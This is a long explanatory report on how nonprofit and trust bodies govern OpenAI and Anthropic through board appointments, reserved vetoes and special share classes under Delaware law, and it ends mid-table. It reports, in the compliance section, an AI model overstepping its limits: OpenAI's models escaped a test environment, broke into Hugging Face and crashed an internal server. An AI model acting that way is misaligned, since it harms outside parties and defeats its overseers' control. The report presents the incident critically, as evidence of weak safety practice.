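# Board Majorities and Reserved Vetoes: How a Mission Body Can Hold Power over an AI Company

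## What kinds of power can a mission body hold over a company?

A mission body is a nonprofit, trust or committee that holds formal power over a company in order to protect a stated public purpose. Two of the leading AI developers have one. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect a majority of the board. Both companies have raised very large sums from investors who expect a return. Much of the time, a company can serve both its purpose and its investors. The mission body matters when the two conflict, for instance when a model that would sell well might be dangerous to release. What the body can do then depends on its particular legal powers.

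Those powers come out of ordinary company law. For AI companies that mostly means the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

### Boards, directors and shares

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, the board hires the chief executive, approves budgets and major deals, and leaves the daily work to managers. It can also dismiss the chief executive. In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, upheld one such dismissal in a dispute within a family company. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a dismissal stands if the directors act in good faith and have a rational business purpose.

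A board acts by vote. Unless the company's own rules require more, directors holding a majority of all the seats must attend (the quorum), and a majority of those attending decides. Those rules are in the certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, and the bylaws. A few steps, such as a merger or a change to the charter, generally also need the stockholders' approval.

Stockholders elect the directors, usually once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, the candidates with the most votes normally win, even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. Fellow directors cannot do this, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, so a board majority that dislikes a colleague has to outvote that person or ask the stockholders to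 remove them.

All of this assumes that every share carries the same rights, but a company can divide its shares into classes, each with its own set of rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a charter give one class full votes, another limited votes and a third none, and lets voting rights depend on outside events, such as a date or the close of a funding round. A charter can also reserve certain board seats for one class to fill, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. These rights need not depend on money, so a handful of shares with almost no claim on the profits can carry the right to elect most of a board. Anthropic's trust holds shares of this kind, as its lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

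### What a public benefit corporation adds

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company work for that company and its stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a stockholder argued that directors should weigh the effect of their decisions on the whole economy, because most investors hold shares across it. The Delaware court kept to what it called a single-firm model, in which directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation. *Modern Portfolio Theory and Delaware Corporate Law* (2024) quotes the passage. The court's opinion gives the example of a firm that can profit by polluting because no law makes it bear the cost. A company could profit from a risky AI release in the same way if others bore the cost of the harm.

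A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that changes its directors' duty by requiring them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that now trade on public markets or plan to.

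Until July 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on what the balancing duty requires. The first case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned a private PBC that raised cash it needed from two existing investors, on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court held this cannot be the sole aim in a PBC and dismissed the claims. The court relied on a safe harbour in the statute, under which a PBC director meets the duty if the balancing decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve.

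That standard is generous to cautious and commercial boards alike. Courts are unlikely to hold directors liable for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons or, in most cases, for releasing it on the same evidence. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 billion of stock in a $100 billion company. At a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

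Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for creating a trust. It argued that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but leaves stockholders as the only people who can elect, remove or sue them. A mission body gives some of that power to other people.

### Choosing who decides, and blocking a decision

Power over a company comes in two basic kinds, board seats and vetoes, and venture capital investors have long used both. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual start-up bargain, in which investors take seats on the board and their preferred shares often let them veto certain major actions. Board seats give investors a say in everything the board does, while a veto only lets them block a short list of actions. Mission bodies have adopted both tools, in four main forms.

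Under full appointment control, the mission body alone chooses every director of the company, as at OpenAI. Under a phased majority, the mission body's share of the seats grows at set dates or funding milestones until it is more than half, as at Anthropic. The mission body then has control in a strict legal sense, because the Delaware Code's rules on conflicted transactions treat anyone who can choose a majority of the directors as a controlling stockholder, however small their financial stake.

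A reserved veto is a right to block decisions on a listed set of matters, but not to direct the company otherwise. The holder often also has a minority of board seats, which let it learn about upcoming decisions.

The fourth form, the mission committee, is a committee of directors with authority over safety or mission questions. A Delaware board can delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, except changing the bylaws and approving matters that legally require a stockholder vote. A mission committee may therefore be able to both block and order actions within its area. But it is vulnerable if its authority comes only from a board resolution, because a later board majority can presumably reverse that with another resolution. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, so that boards could not choose to go without one.

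### An invented example with seven seats

Fernhill AI is an invented company with seven directors. Its mission body, the Fernhill Trust, fills some of the seats and investors fill the others. Each director has one vote, and the ordinary rules on quorum and majorities apply.

Suppose first that the trust fills four of the seven seats. If its four directors attend and vote together, they win every ordinary vote 4–3. They can replace the chief executive, rewrite the budget, start a safety programme or forbid a release. They also make a quorum alone, so the investors' directors cannot block a meeting by staying away. A merger would still need the stockholders' approval.

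Now one of the trust's four directors resigns, leaving three on each side. A tied vote fails, so the trust's directors can no longer dismiss anyone or pass a budget on their own. They can still block a release if Fernhill's rules require board approval for each new model. If the chief executive may release models without approval, they cannot stop a release on their own, because a board order to stop would need a majority. The quorum is still based on all seven seats, so four directors must attend, and the trust's three cannot hold a valid meeting if the investors' three stay away.

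The trust can fill a vacant seat quickly if it has a candidate ready. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the remaining directors from the same share class may fill the seat, and a trust that owns the whole class can normally elect someone by written consent. Finding a qualified person with no conflict of interest may take much longer. A director's absence from a meeting has the same effect as a vacancy, but only for that meeting.

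Suppose instead that the trust has two seats and a veto over model releases. It can stop a release even if the other five directors all favour it, but they can outvote it 5–2 on everything else. The trust cannot remove a chief executive who keeps proposing unsafe models, or fund the testing that might make the next one safe. It can offer its consent to a release in return for more testing, but only while the company wants a release that the trust can veto.

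| What the trust wants to do | Four seats, all filled | Four seats, one vacant | Two seats and a release veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | Yes, 4–3 | No, 3–3 | No, 2–5 |
| Set the budget or start a safety programme | Yes, 4–3 | No, 3–3 | No, 2–5 |
| Stop a release that needs board approval | Yes, 4–3 | Yes, the tie defeats it | Yes, by veto |
| Stop a release that the chief executive can make alone | Yes, by a 4–3 order | No | Yes, if the veto covers it |

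### Directors may vote against the body that chose them

The table assumes that the trust's directors vote as the trust would like. The law does not require them to, and it may forbid them from simply following instructions, because directors owe their duties to the company and to its stockholders as a whole. *Fiduciary Duties* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes a 2026 ruling in which the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not generally recognize constituency directors", meaning directors who serve the group that appointed them. A director who favours that group over the company breaches the duty of loyalty.

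In the best-known example, Air Products wanted to buy a rival, Airgas, whose board was using a poison pill, a device that makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive. Airgas stockholders elected three directors nominated by Air Products. According to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* (2011), the three hired their own advisers, concluded that the Air Products offer was too low, and voted with the other directors to keep the pill.

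The 2026 ruling is closer to the position of a mission body, because it involved a veto. Early investors in Footprint, a packaging company, had paid about $90 million for a class of preferred shares. Their agreement barred the company from changing the class's rights without the vote of the one director the class had chosen. The investors alleged that this director voted for the share issues that led to a rescue financing. Under the terms of that financing, even a $1.2 billion sale of the company would have returned only 4% of their investment. They asked the court to read into the agreement a promise that their director would act in the best interests of the class. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*, refused and dismissed the contract claims, although a companion ruling let some of the fiduciary duty claims continue. A reserved veto is therefore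 more reliable if the mission body itself holds it, because a director can vote for a change that the body opposes.

PBC status reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A PBC's directors must weigh the public benefit alongside the stockholders' financial interests, so a mission body's appointee can lawfully consider the mission but can't consider it alone. An appointee who honestly concludes that a release strikes the right balance may vote for it over the mission body's objection. The mission body can then replace that director, but this affects only future votes.

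### Four tests for comparing the forms

Speed is the time between a mission body learning of a problem and a binding result. The time needed to act and the time needed to stop something should be measured separately, since a veto holder may only have to withhold a signature while a board majority has to meet. The majority can meet by telephone, but it can act in writing without a meeting only if every director consents, including those it expects to outvote.

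A mission body is captured when it comes to serve the executives, investors or staff it exists to check. How well it resists capture depends a good deal on who picks its members and their successors, who can remove them, and where they get their information.

Acceptability to investors is whether people will invest in a company on these terms, and what they ask for in return. A form that deters all investors protects very little, because the company it governs will not be building the most advanced models.

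Performance in a crisis is harder to judge from the documents. It means whether a legal power still works when staff, investors and business partners can respond to its use by leaving. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. By Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman returned to the job five days after his dismissal.

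## How does full appointment control work at OpenAI?

The nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in 2023 ran the business directly. Under the structure OpenAI has since adopted, the nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can veto certain decisions, but otherwise leaves the company to its own board.

### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors chose their own successors, and no outsider could vote a director in or out. By 2019 the directors had decided that donations would never pay for the research they planned, and Microsoft was ready to invest $1 billion. The board moved the business and its staff into a new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, and kept control of it (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

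The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Every investor received a written warning that they might lose everything, that they should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft still committed up to $13 billion, for 49% of the subsidiary.

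Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had campaigned against the later changes, calls this "management-level" control in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit's directors did not have to go through a second board, and according to Fried and Reiter, their only obligation was to the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce that obligation, as Not For Private Gain reminded them in a May 2025 letter. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI.

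In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would be only a large minority stockholder, a change some investors wanted. After talks with the two attorneys general, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The final restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, and removed both the profit cap and the special exclusion for AGI. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

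### The Class N share

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock called Class N. Fried and Reiter read the company's charter as giving the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns even one Class N share. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to 5%, it would still choose every director.

The Foundation can also remove a director at any time. The charter gives the other stockholders a limited removal right. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation may remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or two directors on a board of seven, its size at closing.

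The two-thirds threshold is hard to reach. If every share carried one vote, Microsoft's stake at closing would have been more than a third of the votes that count, so nobody could have used the removal right without Microsoft's support. Even with that support, a removal would have needed the votes of nearly half the shares held by employees and other investors.

The Foundation then fills the empty seats. Investors can remove a particular director but can't install one of their own, so Fried and Reiter conclude that the right has "little bite". But Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use the right against whichever directors take the mission most seriously. That seems a fair concern about individuals, since a director who has watched two colleagues lose their seats may vote more cautiously, even if the Foundation picked the replacements.

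### What the Foundation can veto

The appointment power would be worth little if the company could rewrite its charter to get around it. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI therefore lists six steps that the company cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the public benefit in its charter
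- agreeing to a sale of the company, a similar deal, or a sale of material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for one ordinary class, Class B, which the company may use in acquisitions
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

The last three protect the appointment power itself. If a new investor offered $20 billion on condition that its shares elect two directors, OpenAI Group's board could not accept that condition on its own.

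These are reserved vetoes, and they apply no matter who sits on the company's board. They don't cover the budget, the choice of chief executive, most contracts or lobbying. On those matters the Foundation acts only through the directors it appoints, whereas under the 2019 structure its own board could have decided them directly. The exception is safety, where the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has its own approval right.

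### The mission-only duty

For "safety and security issues" only, OpenAI Group's charter replaces the usual PBC balancing with a rule that directors "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest, and the charter shields them from liability for obeying the rule.

Suppose a model would bring in billions of dollars but might also help people break into computer networks. A director of an ordinary PBC may count that revenue in favour of release, but the clause bars OpenAI Group's directors from doing so. They could still favour release for other reasons, such as an honest belief that the model will speed up medical research and that humanity gains on balance from having it now.

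The clause's reach depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. The attorneys general counted everything the SSC decides, but OpenAI has not published its own reading of the phrase. Fried and Reiter expect the clause to apply widely because most AI projects raise some safety question. Not For Private Gain regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission can conflict, such as those about lobbying.

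Outside the clause, directors have the same balancing duty as at any other public benefit corporation, which leaves them wide discretion to favor profit or the mission. Fried and Reiter think directors could give profit a weight of, say, only 20% and still be within the law.

### What the attorneys general required, and what they can enforce

Charity law gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California authority over OpenAI, though they do not ordinarily supervise how technology companies are run. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Each agreed, subject to conditions, not to object to the restructuring.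 Not For Private Gain counts 20 of these conditions.

The conditions include the appointment power, the six vetoes, the mission-only duty and the SSC's authority. The company must also give the Foundation the staff, research access and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, although the company's own board judges who qualifies. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter and a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. That promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

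The attorneys general can enforce all this through the agreement itself and through general nonprofit law. Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Under nonprofit law, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could step in if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

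In both cases the target would be the nonprofit's conduct or a breach of the agreed terms. An attorney general who merely disagreed with a product decision would have a weak case.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can't veto these changes, but the notice gives it three weeks to hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court to stop them. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will, the means or the political weight to sue, and they see little that anyone else could do in their place.

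### If the Foundation gives up its Class N share

The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N stock. The appointment power and the six vetoes last only as long as the Foundation holds that stock, so they would end together. The Foundation would keep its ordinary shares and any votes they carry, and the other stockholders would presumably gain the power to elect directors.

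The mission-only duty has no such time limit and would stay in the charter. But the Foundation would have lost its veto over changes to that part, and a new board could ask stockholders to delete the duty. The SSC's approval right might survive because it rests on a separate contract between the Foundation and the company, but OpenAI has not published that contract.

The Foundation is not entirely free to give up the share. Its directors would have to explain how losing control served the mission, and an attorney general who disbelieved them could sue. Giving up the share would also almost certainly count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice, although the list of events that require notice does not name it specifically.

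### The same people on both boards

Appointment power normally lets one group of people judge another, but at OpenAI the two groups are nearly the same. When the new structure began, the company's board consisted of seven of the Foundation's eight directors. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the SSC and attends company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI says one reason for the overlap is to avoid "fragmented governance."

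Suppose the seven directors who sit on both boards approve a lobbying campaign against a safety law, and the eighth Foundation director considers this a betrayal of the mission. The Foundation's board has the legal power to replace the company's directors immediately, but seven of its eight members have just voted for the campaign and would have to dismiss themselves. A Foundation board made up of other people might also disagree with the eighth director, but its members would not be reviewing their own decision.

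Despite the overlap, the Foundation's appointment power still keeps investors from choosing the board and makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible. Not For Private Gain points out that this protection helps the directors whatever their motives. If they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power mainly strengthens them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid from Elon Musk.

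The overlap also leaves each director with two sets of duties. On a budget question, the same person must balance profit with the mission when voting as a company director, but must act for the mission when voting as a Foundation director. The conditions require yearly training on the difference, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide. It is doubtful that people can change loyalties between two meetings, but the legal distinction matters because an attorney general can question a decision made for the Foundation on grounds that would fail against one made for the company.

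Fried and Reiter see strong mission control in this overlap, because the people whom the nonprofit trusts with its mission exercise the company's powers themselves. Not For Private Gain treats it as a weakness, because people who run a business also hold the powers meant to check it. Both descriptions are accurate. Which matters more depends on whether the directors put money or mission first when the two conflict, and that can't be determined from the legal documents. The appointment power would clearly be stronger only if most members of the Foundation's board had no seat at the company.

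### Compliance after the first year

In September 2026, about a month before the first anniversary, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 conditions, based on public information.

| Rating | Conditions | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation holds Class N and appoints directors; mission unchanged; SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation's vetoes; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
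| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only duty; staff and resources for the Foundation; independent majority |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and three independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director who serves only the Foundation; first annual report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company is complying. The formal structure was intact, and the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring.

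The most serious rating concerns the mission-only duty, and the evidence for it is indirect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that safety may not have come first. That may be right, but the clause binds directors, and staff made the known decisions. It is not public whether the board or the SSC knew of the earlier warnings, or whether anyone weighed revenue against safety. The incident is clearer evidence of poor safety practice than of a breach of the charter.

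The finding on resources is firmer. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so this may not have been his considered view of the Foundation's role. Still, part-time directors without oversight staff have to rely on the company for nearly everything they know about it.

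Altman is the only company director who is also an employee, so the board meets the independence condition on a narrow reading. Not For Private Gain objects that most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI sector. Its examples include the two newest directors at the time, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, whose companies are both OpenAI customers. OpenAI named them in July 2026 while considering a stock market listing for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Each joined both boards, which increased the overlap in membership.

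### A new Foundation director, and a possible listing

The condition about a second Foundation-only director was still open when the update appeared. On September 9, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable.

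If Christiano stays off the company's board, Delaware's condition is met, since it requires only two Foundation directors without company seats. California's requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC chair to serve only the nonprofit, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025. Read literally, that means one of the existing directors must leave the company's board. This makes some practical difference, because appointing a newcomer adds an independent voice but doesn't reduce the number of directors who sit on both boards. Unless others have left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still do.

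The Foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing described by the *New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At closing, OpenAI described a warrant that gives the Foundation more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

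Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Class N rights if OpenAI goes public, and any new class of stock with votes on directors would generally need the Foundation's approval. But the Foundation could agree to give up some of its rights as part of the listing, after 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the appointment power and the SSC's contract will survive a listing.

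## How does a majority that phases in work at Anthropic?

The OpenAI Foundation has chosen every director of the operating company since the new structure took effect. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began with the right to choose one of five directors, which grew in steps to the right to choose a majority.

### The trust and its special share

Anthropic first planned a mission body in 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company redesigned it in the meantime. When its Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. The stock carries few rights beyond electing and removing some of the directors.

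The LTBT is a purpose trust. Trustees usually manage property for particular people, but the trustees of a purpose trust serve a stated aim. The LTBT's aim matches the company's own, and Morley and colleagues explain that its trustees must balance the pursuit of profit with the mission and the interests of the people Anthropic affects. A PBC's directors must do the same, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission alone.

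The two bodies also answer to different people. If Anthropic's trustees break the terms of the trust, the company can sue to enforce those terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. Unlike the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI, neither the company nor these stockholders represent the public.

The trust has five seats, and its trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

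Anthropic's management still has a voice in the appointment of new trustees. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally calls for independent directors there, but an executive can serve because the exchange exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026.

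Four people now serve as trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in mid-2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026.

The fifth place has been empty since August 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, gave it up to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

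### From one seat in five to four in seven

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, with each increase depending on the passage of time or the company's fundraising. The exact terms became public in 2024, when the site AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trust would gain the right to elect a third director on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever was earlier.

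Fundraising gave the trust the right to a second seat in July 2024 and to a third that November, two and a half years ahead of the deadline. Investors in effect shortened their own period of control by putting in so much money so quickly.

The trust did not use its rights as soon as it acquired them. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

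| Date | What the trust had a right to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | One of five seats, from later that year | Anthropic creates the Class T stock |
| May 2024 | One of five | Anthropic announces Kreps's election |
| July 2024 | Two of five | |
| November 2024 | Three of five, a majority | |
| May 2025 | Three of five | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board |
| February 2026 | Four of seven | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins |
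| April 2026 | Four of seven | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins |
| May 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps resigns |

Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter on the forum LessWrong, infers by elimination that the trust did, because the other three seats belonged to other stockholders.

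If that is right, the trust first had a sitting majority in April 2026, about 17 months after it gained the right to one. It lost that majority the next month.

### Why a company would phase power in

In 2023, Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing in the trust's majority. The trust was an experiment, and a slow start would let the company correct mistakes in the design before much depended on it. The company also supposed that a young firm works best with simple governance and few parties to consult, and that the harm it could do to outsiders grows as it matures. On this view, the trust would get its majority at about the time the public needed it.

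The phase-in also has an obvious commercial reason. Investors in 2023 were buying into a company whose board the trust could not yet control, and Series C and later investors received a board seat of their own. They had some years to see how the trustees behaved.

Anthropic's second reason depends on the timetable matching the danger. A funding milestone is a reasonable proxy for danger, because a developer that has raised $6 billion can train much more powerful models than one that has raised $600 million. But by the time a mission body gets its majority, the company has already chosen its chief executive, main suppliers and commercial strategy, and changing any of them is much harder than it would have been at the start.

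While the trust was in the minority, it could not replace the chief executive, set a budget or halt a release. With one director in five, it could be sure only that its director could speak at board meetings and read the board's papers.

The trust's second board seat allowed its two directors, if they voted together, to protect the trust's route to a majority, though they still could not direct the company. Under the 2024 charter, any change to the trust's special rights needed the approval of 75% of the board, as well as a large stockholder vote. When the trust had one director, the other four made up 80% of the board and could approve a change without that director. Once the trust had two, the other three made up only 60%, too few to approve a change.

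### The empty seat and the chief executive's extra vote

Kreps's resignation left three directors from the trust's side and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected. The seat was still vacant in early October 2026.

In the Fernhill example, a vacancy like this left the trust able to block but not to act, because a tied vote fails. But according to loops, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

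Suppose a new model had needed the board's approval during the summer of 2026, and the trust's three directors thought it too dangerous while the other three wanted to release it. Dario Amodei could have broken the 3–3 tie and approved it. The vacancy therefore took away the trust's power to block decisions as well as its power to make them. The conflict rule would presumably have kept Amodei from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but the motion would still have failed because it lacked a majority.

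The trust's directors might still have blocked a decision by staying away from the meeting, if Anthropic followed the ordinary quorum rule of four directors out of seven. But directors who do this risk a lawsuit, and they can't keep boycotting meetings for long at a company that needs its board.

There is no evidence that the six directors ever split this way, and the trust could elect a fourth director whenever it found one. It went at least four months without doing so, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. loops urged the trustees to fill the seat. A majority of one is fragile when the other side holds the casting vote. Here, a single resignation moved control from the trust's directors to the chief executive they were supposed to oversee.

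### Advance notice, and whether the trust has a veto

The trust can appoint directors, but the trustees cannot themselves forbid a decision. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can fill the board and block important decisions, which is misleading, at least if it means that the trustees can block them directly.

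What the trust has is a right to advance notice. The 2024 charter required Anthropic to give it five calendar days' warning before any sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. By September 2026 the list also included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to loops. A notice right does not stop anything. The trust has to turn it into a block, which takes several steps:

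1. The trustees learn of the plan and decide that they object.
2. They ask the directors they elected to vote against it.
3. If those directors refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
4. The new directors consider the matter for themselves, as the law requires, and outvote the rest of the board.

Five calendar days, perhaps including a weekend, is very little time for all this. It could be enough if the sitting directors already agree with the trustees. If they don't, the trustees need replacements who are ready to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies within days and make a hard decision immediately. Until the trust could elect a majority, the sequence would have failed at the fourth step no matter how fast the trustees moved.

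Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company must give to buyers of its shares, supports this account. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's nearest thing to a true veto comes from the charter of September 2026, under which Anthropic could not convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. This protects the trust's power to appoint, as some of the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes do for the Foundation. But neither Morley and colleagues nor loops describes anything like the Foundation's veto over a sale of the company, or the power of its Safety and Security Committee to halt a release.

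A risky release might also never come to Anthropic's board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the prospectus to who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. If the chief executive can release a model alone, a tied board would not stop the release.

Most of the trustees' influence is probably informal. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI risks, and they reportedly influenced the 2026 decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. That episode is weak evidence about the trust's formal power, because management chose the limits itself and the trustees did not have to overrule anyone.

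### The structure after the November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The trust kept its four seats after the listing, which also gave the seven co-founders a large new power alongside the trust's. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
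|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
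| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers most of what stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of those three and preferred investors elected the third. Now the founders decide all three seats with their single share.

| Seats | Who elects them after the listing | Directors as of October 2026 |
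|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust, through Class T | Reed Hastings (lead independent director), Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
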